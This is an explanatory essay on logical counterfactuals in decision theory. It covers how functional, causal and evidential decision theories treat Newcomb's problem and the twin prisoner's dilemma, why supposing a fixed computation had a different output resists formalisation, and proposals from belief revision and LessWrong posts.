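# Logical counterfactuals in decision theory: what they are, what type of thing they are, and why they have not been formalised

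## Why some decision theories suppose that a fixed computation had a different output

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if a computation had a different output or a mathematical statement had a different truth value. An example is "If 91 were prime, a program that lists the primes would print it", since 91 is actually 7 times 13. Logical counterfactuals matter to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose among its options, because one family of theories uses them to compare those options. In these *logical decision theories*, an agent chooses as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes or predicts that procedure.

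Of these theories, functional decision theory (FDT) is the most relevant to this subject. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to two older theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises each theory in one line. An EDT agent chooses the most auspicious action, a CDT agent chooses the action with the best effects, and an FDT agent chooses the output of her decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm. The rules agree in most everyday choices but recommend different actions when something else copies or predicts the agent.

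### Two prisoners who reason alike

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If they differ, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way and will reach the same conclusion.

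A CDT agent considers what her act would cause. Nothing she does can affect her twin's choice in the other room, so she treats that choice as a fixed fact she doesn't know. Defecting pays her $1,000 more whichever choice her twin makes, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way and also defects, and each gets $1,000.

An EDT agent chooses the act she would be happier to learn she had performed. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would also learn that her twin had, so she cooperates.

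The FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. She treats her reasoning as a single procedure that runs in both rooms, and she considers what that procedure should output. She gets $1,000,000 if it outputs cooperation, because both then cooperate, and $1,000 if it outputs defection, because both then defect.

FDT's defenders argue that its extra machinery is needed because EDT, though it also recommends cooperation, lets too many correlations count. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) illustrates this with a blackmailer who is honest and predicts people well. She finds out whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. She then sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is clean and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent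 who receives it pays, because paying is then a sure sign of a clean house, even though it has no effect on the termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. The FDT agent reasons that a different output of her procedure would change whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

A defender of FDT therefore wants a way of supposing "I act otherwise" that keeps the link to the twin but drops the link to the termites. The logical counterfactual is meant to provide this, since treating the act as evidence keeps both links and considering only its causal effects drops both.

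### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this type in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and she has since left. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

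The CDT agent reasons that box B is already full or already empty, and that taking box A as well adds $1,000 either way, so she takes both. Usually the predictor has foreseen this and left box B empty, so she gets only $1,000.

The FDT agent reasons that, to be right so often, the predictor must have an accurate representation of how she decides, whether a mental model, a page of notes or a simulation. This representation is in effect her twin. David Lewis had argued in 1979 that the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. She therefore compares the two possible outputs of her decision function. If it returns "one box", box B is 99% likely to be full and her expected payoff is $990,000. If it returns "two boxes", box B is 99% likely to be empty and her expected payoff is $11,000, so she takes one box. With these payoffs, one-boxing is better for an FDT agent whenever the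 predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, and the same threshold applies to a twin who matches her only some of the time.

These two agents can agree on every fact about the situation, including that no signal travels backwards in time, but disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice. The CDT agent holds the contents of the box fixed and lets the prediction differ from her act, so if the predictor is perfect, she has to imagine it failing on this one occasion. The FDT agent assumes that the prediction still matches her act, and lets the contents of the box vary with her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the CDT agent's reasoning to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

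Causal decision theorists do not accept that any of this shows two-boxing to be a mistake. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article on the website Arbital, reproduces a passage by James Joyce in which a two-boxer admits that she wishes she were the type of person the predictor rewards, but adds that the extra $1,000 was there for the taking whatever her type. Philosophers remain divided over who is right. Whichever side is right, we need to know what FDT's supposition means before we can work out what FDT recommends in a new case or judge that recommendation.

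### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that FDT uses *subjunctive dependence*. They illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other also shows 7336, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function, so if its output were different, both calculators would display something different. The possibility of a malfunction, such as a cosmic ray striking one of the circuits, weakens this connection, but the reading on one calculator is still good evidence about the other.

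Two calculators given the same problem would display the same answer even if they had no shared causal history to explain the agreement. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that one of them is on the other side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves.

Causal dependence is a special case of the wider relation. For example, if a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, she would have written something else if it had shown something else. Correlation alone is not enough. Suppose the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink.

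The difference can reverse FDT's advice. Levinstein and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor bases its prediction only on eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. The prediction correlates with what blue-eyed people do, but it does not depend on the output of her decision function, so a different output would not change what is in the box.

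FDT can then be defined by analogy with CDT. A CDT agent imagines that her act changes, along with whatever it causes, and holds the rest of the world fixed. An FDT agent does the same with the output of her decision function and whatever subjunctively depends on that output.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

The trouble lies in the words "imagines that the output of her decision function changes". An ordinary counterfactual concerns something that could have happened differently. Suppose nobody struck a certain match, and someone says that it would have lit if struck. This claim may be hard to assess, since the match may have been damp, but it was possible to strike the match. A complete description of a world in which someone strikes it would contain no contradiction.

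Let A() be the agent's decision function, written as a program, and suppose that it returns "cooperate" in the twin dilemma. To evaluate defecting, the agent must suppose that A() returns "defect". But A() is deterministic and its input is fixed, so its output follows from its definition, just as 7336 follows from the definition of addition, and it returns "cooperate" in every possible world. Possible worlds can differ in which program a particular brain runs and whether it runs that program without error. For example, a cosmic ray could flip the agent's answer to "defect". A() would still return "cooperate" in that world, and the flipped answer would give no reason to think that the twin defects too.

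Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) brought the term into this debate in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, using it for logically impossible counterfactuals. An agent who compares several outputs of A() is considering counterpossibles in every case but one, though she usually does not know which case is the exception while she is deliberating. The other outputs are still impossible, and Arbital compares them to 2 + 2 equalling 5.

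The usual tools for handling suppositions fail when we suppose that a computation had an output it does not have. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. The statement "A() returns 'defect'" contradicts the definition of A(), so together they imply that the agent receives $1,000, that she receives $1,001,000, and that she receives nothing. The standard philosophical treatment of counterfactuals does no better. Under this treatment, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in all the worlds most like ours in which the "if" clause holds. There are no possible worlds in which A() returns "defect", so every counterfactual that begins with that supposition is true. Claims about what would follow from defecting therefore cannot help anyone decide whether to defect.

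Some impossible suppositions seem more sensible than others. It takes a moment to see that 91 is not prime, but it is immediately absurd to suppose that 91 is prime on some occasions and composite on others. Arbital concludes that someone who must imagine 91 as prime should at least imagine it as prime all the time, and that an agent who imagines A() returning "defect" should likewise imagine every instance of A() returning it. Levinstein and Soares consider this constraint the most important one, and hold that the outputs of all copies of a function change together under whatever theory of these suppositions turns out to be right. The constraint is enough for the twin dilemma, but it does not determine what to suppose about a predictor who uses a rough approximation of A(), or about the rest of mathematics.

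CDT has a seemingly similar difficulty, since a physical agent in a deterministic world can perform only one action, yet a CDT agent imagines performing others. Yudkowsky and Soares use this parallel to answer the charge that FDT agents are deluded about what they can control. That reply seems fair, but it does less to justify supposing that a fixed computation had a different output. A different physical action conflicts only with the laws of nature and the actual past taken together, so it can occur in a consistent world with a different past, whereas no change to the past would make A() return something else.

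### What FDT's authors say about the gap

Yudkowsky and Soares write that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. CDT can use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has developed equivalent methods for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT remains underspecified until someone supplies an account of counterpossible reasoning or reformulates the theory to do without one. They add that FDT also needs a theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. They proceed without either because they think it is clear what ought to change in the cases they discuss.

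Yet Yudkowsky and Soares judge the difficulty to be "technical rather than philosophical", because people already reason this way. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, of the form "how would this predictor's prediction change if my algorithm had a different output?" People often notice when someone is predicting them, and they handle such questions fairly well.

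The argument from conjectures is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician who supposes the twin prime conjecture false does not know whether she is supposing something impossible, whereas an FDT agent may know, or very nearly know, that she is. Fiona, the FDT agent in the 2017 paper's worked examples, is almost certain that she takes one box, but she must still work out what would happen if her algorithm returned "two boxes". For her case, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a proved theorem. They suggest that if Fermat's last theorem were false, we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties. They may be right. People find the suggestion intelligible, which is some evidence that heuristics for such reasoning exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim no more than that. But it does not show that every question of this kind has one right answer that a formal theory could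 give.

Soares had been more doubtful in an earlier paper. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic algorithm that violates the laws of logic in order to output something other than what it outputs. They ask how this would affect other algorithms, which laws of logic it would violate, and how the violation would affect other logical statements. They were not sure that these questions are meaningful, or that any satisfactory method of answering them exists. They thought a better theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about statements whose truth logic or arithmetic already fixes) might help. The more confident view of 2017 came with no construction to support it. Two philosophers have since questioned whether FDT needs the impossible supposition. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who chooses a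 given act, which is an ordinary contingent matter. Alexander Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the problem arises only on a strong assumption that rarely holds of human beings.

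## What goes into a logical counterfactual and what should come out

The answer to what would happen if A() returned "defect" could be a list of sentences that would be true, a probability for each sentence, a model of an altered world, or only a number for how good defecting looks. An agent needs only the number to choose, though a theory usually derives it from one of the others. A proposal that fails as one kind of answer may succeed as another, so judging a proposal requires knowing which kind it is meant to give.

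### Four kinds of answer

| Type | Input | Output | Example from Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connective | Two sentences | A third sentence, true or false | "If A() returned 'two boxes', box B would be empty" |
| Supposition | Two sentences and the agent's beliefs | A probability | 0.99 that box B would be empty |
| Hypothetical | A world model and an action | An altered world model | A model in which she takes both boxes and box B is probably empty |
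| Valuation | An action, with the agent's model and utilities | A utility | $11,000 |

Philosophers write the connective as □→, so A □→ B means "if A were true, B would be true". A □→ B is itself a sentence, so unlike a probability, a model or a utility, it can be part of a longer sentence, such as "The predictor knows that box B would be empty if A() returned 'two boxes'".

Supposing A gives B a probability, written P(B || A). An agent who has a counterfactual connective can define this as the probability of the conditional, so that P(B || A) = P(A □→ B). Kocurek adopts this definition for simplicity when comparing CDT and FDT.

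For ordinary suppositions the definition works well. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) sets out the two standard pieces. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that A □→ B is true when B holds in the closest possible world where A holds. David Lewis's *imaging*, from 1976, moves the probability of each world where A is false to the closest world where A is true. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, u, v and w. A and B both hold in u, A holds without B in v, and A is false in w. The closest world to w where A is true is u. Stalnaker's conditional is true in u and w, so its probability is 2/3. Imaging moves w's probability to u, so B also gets 2/3. Ordinary conditional probability, P(B | A), discards w and gives 1/2.

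In general, we can't recover the connective from the probability. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to a coin's landing heads if tossed. She may think there is a fact about how it would land but not know what it is, or she may think there is no such fact. Lewis also proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no connective has a probability that always equals P(B | A). So a theory that gives probabilities under a supposition may not give any conditionals.

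Some theories of supposition give only a yes or a no for each sentence. Eva and colleagues connect these to the numerical theories with a threshold t, which is greater than one half: the agent accepts B under a supposition if B's probability under that supposition is at least t. This loses information that a choice can depend on. If Newcomb's predictor is right only 60% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $600,000 and taking two has an expected value of $401,000. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent accepts neither "box B would be full" nor "box B would be empty" under either supposition, so she can't use what she accepts to compare the expected values.

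Yudkowsky and Soares work mainly with hypotheticals. The agent has a world model M, and for each action a she alters M to get the hypothetical M^{a↪}, which represents what the world would look like if she took a. An agent who has P(B || A) for every pair of sentences can build M^{a↪} by fixing A as "my decision function returns a" and taking P(B || A) for every other sentence B. Her hypotheticals give P(B || A) only where A is about her own action, so they don't cover what would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false.

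They may leave out much about her actions too. Yudkowsky and Soares allow M^{a↪} to be a mental image, a table giving the probability of each outcome, or a rough summary of such a table. A table of payoffs for Newcomb's problem need not mention the predictor.

The agent gets the valuation V_a by averaging her utility over M^{a↪}. Averaging discards the outcomes, so a valuation of $990,000 could come from a sure payment of that amount or from a 99% chance of $1,000,000. She can choose using the valuations alone, and strictly she needs to know only which action has the highest one.

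A theory has to provide more than a valuation of the options, because the values for one problem don't determine the values for the next. EDT and FDT assign the same values to the two options in Newcomb's problem, but they give opposite advice about the blackmail letter. Judging a construction therefore requires examining the hypotheticals that produce the values.

### What the world model has to contain

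For some kinds of supposition, M has to include more than the agent's probabilities. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) gives a worked example in which Alice, an office worker, supposes that the fire alarm is going off. Before supposing this, she assigns a probability of 0.5% to a fire and 16% to an evacuation.

If Alice supposes that the alarm went off as though she had learned it, the probability of a fire rises to 3.2%, since fires set off alarms. If she supposes instead that the alarm went off independently of what came before, as though by a malfunction, the probability of a fire stays at 0.5%. The probability of an evacuation rises to 98% either way. The first result follows from Alice's probabilities alone, but the second also requires a graph of what causes what.

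Gebharter and colleagues build another network with the same joint probabilities but with an arrow from the alarm to the fire. They use it only for calculation. If Alice mistook it for a causal graph and supposed that the alarm had malfunctioned, her probability of a fire would rise to 3.2%, even though her joint probabilities were the same as before.

An FDT agent also needs a model with variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. Yudkowsky and Soares include one for 6288 + 1048, which they hope puts most of its probability on 7336. Another variable stands for the output of FDT when run on her own model. This self-reference is harmless, because she can have a variable for that output without knowing its value. A 1938 theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

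### Three readings of the arrow

Yudkowsky and Soares use one formula for all three decision theories:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an action, x is what the agent has observed, o is a possible outcome, and U(o) is its utility. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o occurs in the hypothetical scenario where the agent takes a after observing x. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by this probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

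EDT, CDT and FDT interpret the arrow differently. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce argued that causal and evidential theorists disagree about the perspective from which an agent should evaluate her options, but have no essential disagreement about value. The agent takes up that perspective by supposing that she performs each option. Yudkowsky and Soares add FDT as a further answer to the question of which perspective she should use.

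For EDT, the arrow is ordinary conditional probability, P(o | x, a). CDT and FDT reject this reading because what is probable given an act can differ from what would happen if the agent took it. Suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1 bill, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had picked up the $1 bill instead of the $100 bill, she would have been poorer. CDT therefore sets the variable for her physical act, and FDT sets the variable for the output of her decision function.

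Newcomb's problem shows how much turns on the reading. For an FDT agent facing a 99% accurate predictor, the formula yields the two payoffs from the previous section as follows:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent gets the same two figures by conditioning on her act. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for her one-boxing, but their probabilities give $990,000.) A CDT agent uses the same probability of a full box B in both of her hypotheticals, so she calculates that two-boxing yields $1,000 more. All three agents use the same formula and payoffs, so they disagree only because of the probabilities that the arrow supplies.

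The three theories also differ in how the agent uses the observation x. EDT and CDT agents condition on what they have seen, whereas an FDT agent changes which output she supposes, from "what my function returns" to "what my function returns on seeing x". This matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B if and only if the agent is expected to leave box A behind on seeing both full. An FDT agent who sees that box B is full still evaluates two-boxing with a hypothetical in which box B is probably empty. She values one-boxing at $990,010 and two-boxing at $11,000, so she leaves the visible $1,000. Many people find this choice absurd. It shows that a hypothetical in FDT can contradict the agent's own observations as well as the definition of A().

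Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a more general operator, called `true`, that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario where the sentence holds. The agent could use it to ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. But they concede that it is not clear how to define such an operator. Their working version of FDT needs only M^{a↪}, which is a smaller task, but someone must still find a graph of logical dependence and supply it along with the agent's beliefs.

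### If Fermat's last theorem were false

The general task is much harder, as an example from number theory shows. In a December 2024 question on the forum LessWrong, *How Counterfactual Are Logical Counterfactuals?*, Donald Hobson treats the result of supposing one logical proposition as a function f from logical propositions to numbers between 0 and 1. Propositions that would be true under the supposition get 1, and propositions that would be false get 0. In the notation used above, f(B) is P(B || A) with A held fixed.

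Hobson takes A to be the negation of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He would still expect 2 + 2 to equal 4, so he puts f("2 + 2 = 4") above 0.9. He would also expect trivial rephrasings of the theorem to be false, or mostly false. He then asks what values f assigns to statements about counterexamples, since the theorem can be false only if one exists.

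Perhaps f picks a particular counterexample, such as Hobson's 14³ + 26³ = 29³. The left side is 20,320 and the right side is 24,389, so setting them equal gives 0 = 4,069, and the ordinary rules of arithmetic soon give other values for 2 + 2. A function that accepts this counterexample and keeps 2 + 2 = 4 has to block some very simple inferences, and the supposition does not determine which. There is also no evident reason to prefer this counterexample to any other.

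Perhaps f spreads its probability over many counterexamples, giving each a little and 1 to the claim that at least one exists. This seems closer to how a person would think about it. But anyone with a calculator can refute each candidate, as we just did with Hobson's. If f gives refuted candidates 0, its values depend on how much arithmetic someone has done. With enough arithmetic, any given candidate ends up at 0, while the claim that at least one exists stays at 1.

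Hobson's remaining suggestion is that the counterexample to Fermat's last theorem could involve a non-standard number. The usual axioms of arithmetic are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures that contain extra elements, greater than all the ordinary numbers. A counterexample among these extra elements would leave 2 + 2 = 4 and every other ordinary sum unchanged. But a structure that satisfies a set of axioms also satisfies whatever they prove, so the suggestion can work only with axioms too weak to prove Fermat's last theorem.

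Nonstandard models of arithmetic, which contain extra numbers, do not help decision theory. When A() halts after finitely many steps and returns "cooperate", even very weak axioms of arithmetic prove that it returns "cooperate" and nothing else, so A() does not return "defect" in any model of those axioms, including the nonstandard ones.

Hobson does not answer his own question, and there is reason to doubt that it has a single answer. But an agent choosing between two boxes may not need one, because her payoff does not depend on which numbers would violate Fermat's last theorem. The function f has to give every proposition a value, whereas M^{a↪} can leave most of mathematics unspecified and V_a does not involve the question at all. The difficulty returns when someone in the problem makes the payoff depend on such a proposition, or when the agent needs mathematics to work out what a predictor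 would do.

### Fact or instrument

If two theorists construct different hypotheticals for the same action, it isn't obvious that one of them must be wrong. Stalnaker's semantics suggests that a counterfactual describes how things stand in other possible worlds, which would give the theorists a fact to disagree about. Yudkowsky and Soares instead call hypotheticals "decision-theoretic instruments constructed from beliefs". They compare them to notes on scratch paper, which are useful for a moment and may not represent much. On this view, a hypothetical is neither a belief nor a world that exists apart from the agent's mind.

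This answers one objection to FDT. An agent who writes "A() returns 'two boxes'" on scratch paper doesn't believe it, any more than someone doing a proof by contradiction believes her starting assumption.

The instrument view still leaves a question of fact, though it is about the graph rather than the hypothetical. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their formula works given a graph that accurately describes how changing a logical variable affects the others, and a graph can be accurate only if there are facts for it to describe. They give their FDT agent different graphs for Newcomb's problem and for a problem in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, because the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on her decision function and the cancer does not. An agent who swapped the graphs would be mistaken about her situation. FDT still has no methods for logical graphs comparable to Pearl's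 for causal graphs.

One could try to do without facts here too. Kocurek suggests that no single graph or ordering of worlds works in every case, and that artificial agents might use standard machine learning to find which ones earn the most utility in typical scenarios. This is appealing because we can observe how much utility agents earn without evaluating any counterfactual. But it gives little guidance in problems unlike those in the training set, and a causal decision theorist will deny that the utility earned is the right test when a predictor rewards one-boxers.

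*Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals*, a rough sketch posted on LessWrong, proposes that a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if she does not explicitly know it to be false. She may suppose that 3871 is prime until she finds that it is 7 × 7 × 79. On this account, two agents can disagree about which suppositions are legitimate without either having made an error. Some writers go further and hold that there are no counterfactuals to be right or wrong about.

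### Conditions on any candidate

Whatever its type and status, a candidate has to meet some minimum conditions if an agent is to choose with it.

The antecedent must hold in the result. Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), describes a family of decision theories that rank acts by their expected value on the supposition that they are performed. He requires only that supposing A turns one probability function into another that gives A probability 1. Eva and colleagues regard this as part of what supposing means, since someone who did not end up accepting A would hardly have supposed it. In the logical case, the condition rules out substituting a world where a cosmic ray flips the agent's answer, because A() still returns "cooperate" there.

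An impossible antecedent should not imply every consequent. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the pair "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" and "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is". Whales presumably could not have been fish, so orthodox semantics makes both true.

For example, suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that A() returns "one box" and accepts the orthodox semantics. She is then certain of every conditional that begins "if A() returned 'two boxes'", so each of the four possible payoffs gets probability 1. The formula therefore values two-boxing at $1,001,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,000 + $0 = $2,002,000, which is more than the largest possible payoff.

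The usual rules for supposition don't prevent this. Eva and colleagues discuss a standard theory of belief revision whose consistency rule applies only when the supposition is not itself a contradiction. The theory also requires logically equivalent suppositions to have the same result. If arithmetic counts as part of logic, all arithmetical falsehoods are equivalent, so supposing that A() returns "defect" would have the same result as supposing that 91 is prime. Kocurek mentions a weaker rule that fits better, which says that two suppositions have the same results if each makes the other certain, though he does not claim that it always holds.

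Avoiding contradiction is not enough, because a consistent supposition can still change far too much. *Validity Criterion* therefore also calls for the changes to be local. Its example is 2 + 2 = 5, which would change the result of almost every sum if we let it spread through arithmetic.

The output must also be usable in an expectation, so the probabilities of the rival outcomes must add up to 1. The $2,002,000 came from probabilities that add up to 4. The sum can also be less than 1. J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest causal theories assumed a definite fact about which outcome each act would lead to. If there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, then neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true. Each gets probability 0, and a bet on the coin appears to be worth nothing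 whatever the stakes. Later causal theorists required only definite chances, or something weaker. Whether the probability axioms can still hold under an impossible supposition is disputed.

Finally, the method must treat all the possible actions alike, even though at most one of the agent's suppositions about the output of A() is true. If the method works well for the true supposition but badly for the others, the agent can't use the results to compare actions, even if each hypothetical looks reasonable by itself.

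This can happen in EDT even without a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100 who believes that she almost always takes the $1. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent reasons that if she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has probably struck her and she will lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1. Her belief about herself is then correct, so she has no reason to revise it. A logical counterfactual could go wrong in the same way if the agent supposed that A() returned an unexpected output and inferred that something had broken.

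## Deciding what the agent must ignore about itself

In 2009 the computer scientist Gary Drescher described how an agent could go wrong by reasoning correctly about herself. Suppose she is choosing from a numbered list of actions, each worth as many dollars as its number. She has worked out that action 7 is worth $7. She then supposes that she takes action 6. Because she knows that she always takes the most valuable action, she concludes that action 6 must be worth at least $7.

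Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* began as a reply to Drescher. (Timeless decision theory was Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT.) In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky granted that the conclusion about action 6 would be reasonable for an agent who had chosen, forgotten her choice, and then learned from a trustworthy source that she had taken action 6. But an agent who only supposes an output has to avoid some of the conclusions she would draw from observing it. In his example, if we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that someone else did, but it doesn't follow that someone else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald had not.

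Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, saw no need for a prohibition. His agent would work out what happens when "return action 6" replaces her own code, without considering why she chose action 6. Yet Dai also wanted her to assume, while predicting, that action 6 is better than action 7, and to discard that assumption afterwards. If a very similar agent is about to face the same choice, the assumption leads her to predict that the other agent will take action 6 too. The same assumption therefore supports an inference that logical decision theorists want, about the other agent's choice, and one they don't want, about the value of the action.

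Another participant suggested letting the imagined agent believe whatever she likes, as long as the real agent doesn't adopt those beliefs. Someone replied that this would still require a rule for which inferences may pass from one agent to the other. Nobody in the discussion gave one.

### What the agent may already know

Dai set out the general problem in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A decision algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output Y, and "run S" does not count as an answer to how it should choose.

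An agent in this position could learn Y by reading S and reasoning about it or, if she has time, by running S on X. She may also be able to infer Y from observations in X that depend on it, such as the sight of a box that is full only because a predictor expected a certain choice.

FDT adds another piece of self-knowledge. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares make the FDT agent certain that she follows FDT, and that she stays certain under every supposition. He finds no explanation of why she should. An agent such as Fiona knows that she will take one box because she is certain that she follows FDT, and she stays certain that she follows it even while supposing that FDT returned "two boxes".

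### Dropping a belief

The agent cannot yet follow an instruction to ignore how she decides. Suppose her program is the single line "return 2 + 3". She believes that this is her program and she believes ordinary arithmetic, which together entail that A() = 5. We ask her to suppose that A() = 10. A predictor has read the program and predicted its output by doing the sum.

She could drop the belief about her code and suppose that she runs some other program, which returns 10. But the predictor read "return 2 + 3", so he still predicted 5, and her supposed action is no longer linked to his prediction. To restore the link, she must also suppose that he read different code. Yudkowsky and Soares found the same difficulty in a variant of FDT whose agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. The predictor is predicting her actual function, so she has to imagine him predicting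 as though that function behaved like the other one. This is the impossible supposition that the variant was meant to avoid.

She could instead keep the code and drop enough arithmetic to allow 2 + 3 = 10. The predictor did the same sum, so he predicted 10 and the link remains. But every other sum of 2 and 3 changes too. If someone put two $1,000 bundles in a box and then three more, the box would contain $10,000.

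Or she could keep both beliefs but refuse to infer A() = 5 from them. She could still do the predictor's sum, adding 2 and 3, and conclude that he predicted 5. If she refuses that inference too, she needs another rule for working out what he predicted.

This is a small case of Soares and Fallenstein's question about which laws of logic a deviant algorithm would violate. The general theory of how to give up a belief might answer it. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard version in 1985. They were not writing about decision functions, so applying their rules to A() extends their theory.

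In this theory, an agent's beliefs form a set that includes everything they imply. To suppose something she believes to be false, she first *contracts* the set by removing the denial of the supposition, along with whatever other beliefs must go so that the rest don't imply the denial. She then adds the supposition and draws the consequences. Contraction always removes the denial unless it is a logical truth, in which case the set doesn't change.

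If arithmetic counts as logic, it is a logical truth that the program "return 2 + 3" returns 5. Contraction therefore removes nothing, and adding that the program returns 10 produces a contradiction. The agent can still give up the belief that this is her program, but then she is supposing that she runs different code.

If arithmetic counts as ordinary belief, contraction works but has many possible results. She can remove just enough by giving up either the belief about her code or some piece of arithmetic. The theory leaves the choice to her, either directly or through how firmly she ranks each belief.

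She can't avoid the choice by treating all the minimal removals equally. If she keeps only what they have in common, then after adding A() = 10 she provably believes only A() = 10 and its logical consequences, so she no longer believes that there is a predictor. If she picks a single minimal removal, she provably ends up with an opinion on every sentence in her language, including those on which she previously had none. A ranking that protected the predictor's reliability and most of arithmetic might give the results that FDT's defenders want, but whoever supplied it would already have decided what the supposition changes.

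In this theory, an agent cannot refuse an inference step, because a set of beliefs must contain everything its members imply.

### Stopping the agent from deriving it again

Even if the agent knows which belief to drop, she may derive it again. If she deletes "A() = 5" but keeps her code and arithmetic, her next calculation restores it. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post by Bunthut, is an attempt to prevent this. In a comment, Bunthut describes what happens without such protection. A system asked to suppose that X is false reasons normally until it is about to derive X, then derives not-X instead. It carries on reasoning correctly, soon derives X by another route, and so contradicts itself.

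Bunthut adapts Pearl's causal graphs, using propositions as the nodes and inferences as the links. Ordinary inferences often combine several premises, which makes it hard to say which premise to cut. Bunthut therefore borrows a formulation of logic from Hobson in which every inference rewrites one statement as a single equivalent one. Every link then runs in both directions, and a proof is a path through the graph.

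Bunthut removes a whole set of statements, because if only the node "A() = 5" were removed, the agent could go around it through the double negation, "it is not the case that A() is not 5". To find out whether a conclusion Q would hold, we choose a set such that every proof of Q passes through at least one statement in it, and we include no more statements than this requires. We then mark each statement in the set as kept or reversed. The agent may no longer use the inferences that led into the set from outside, and has to reason onwards from the marked statements. If it reaches Q, then Q would have been true, and if it reaches the negation of Q, then Q would have been false.

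Bunthut calls the scheme unworkable as it stands. It determines what follows from altering a set of statements, but an agent starts with one supposition, such as A() = 10, and Bunthut did not find a way to get from that to the right set and markings. Bunthut suggests that the supposition alone may not determine a unique answer, and that the agent may need to know more about the context in which someone is asking.

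The graph stops the agent from deriving the old answer again, but someone must still decide which other statements change with that answer. For example, the set could contain "the predictor's sum comes to 5", which we could mark as reversed or as kept. The prediction matches the agent's supposed output only if we mark the statement as reversed.

### Observations that depend on the decision

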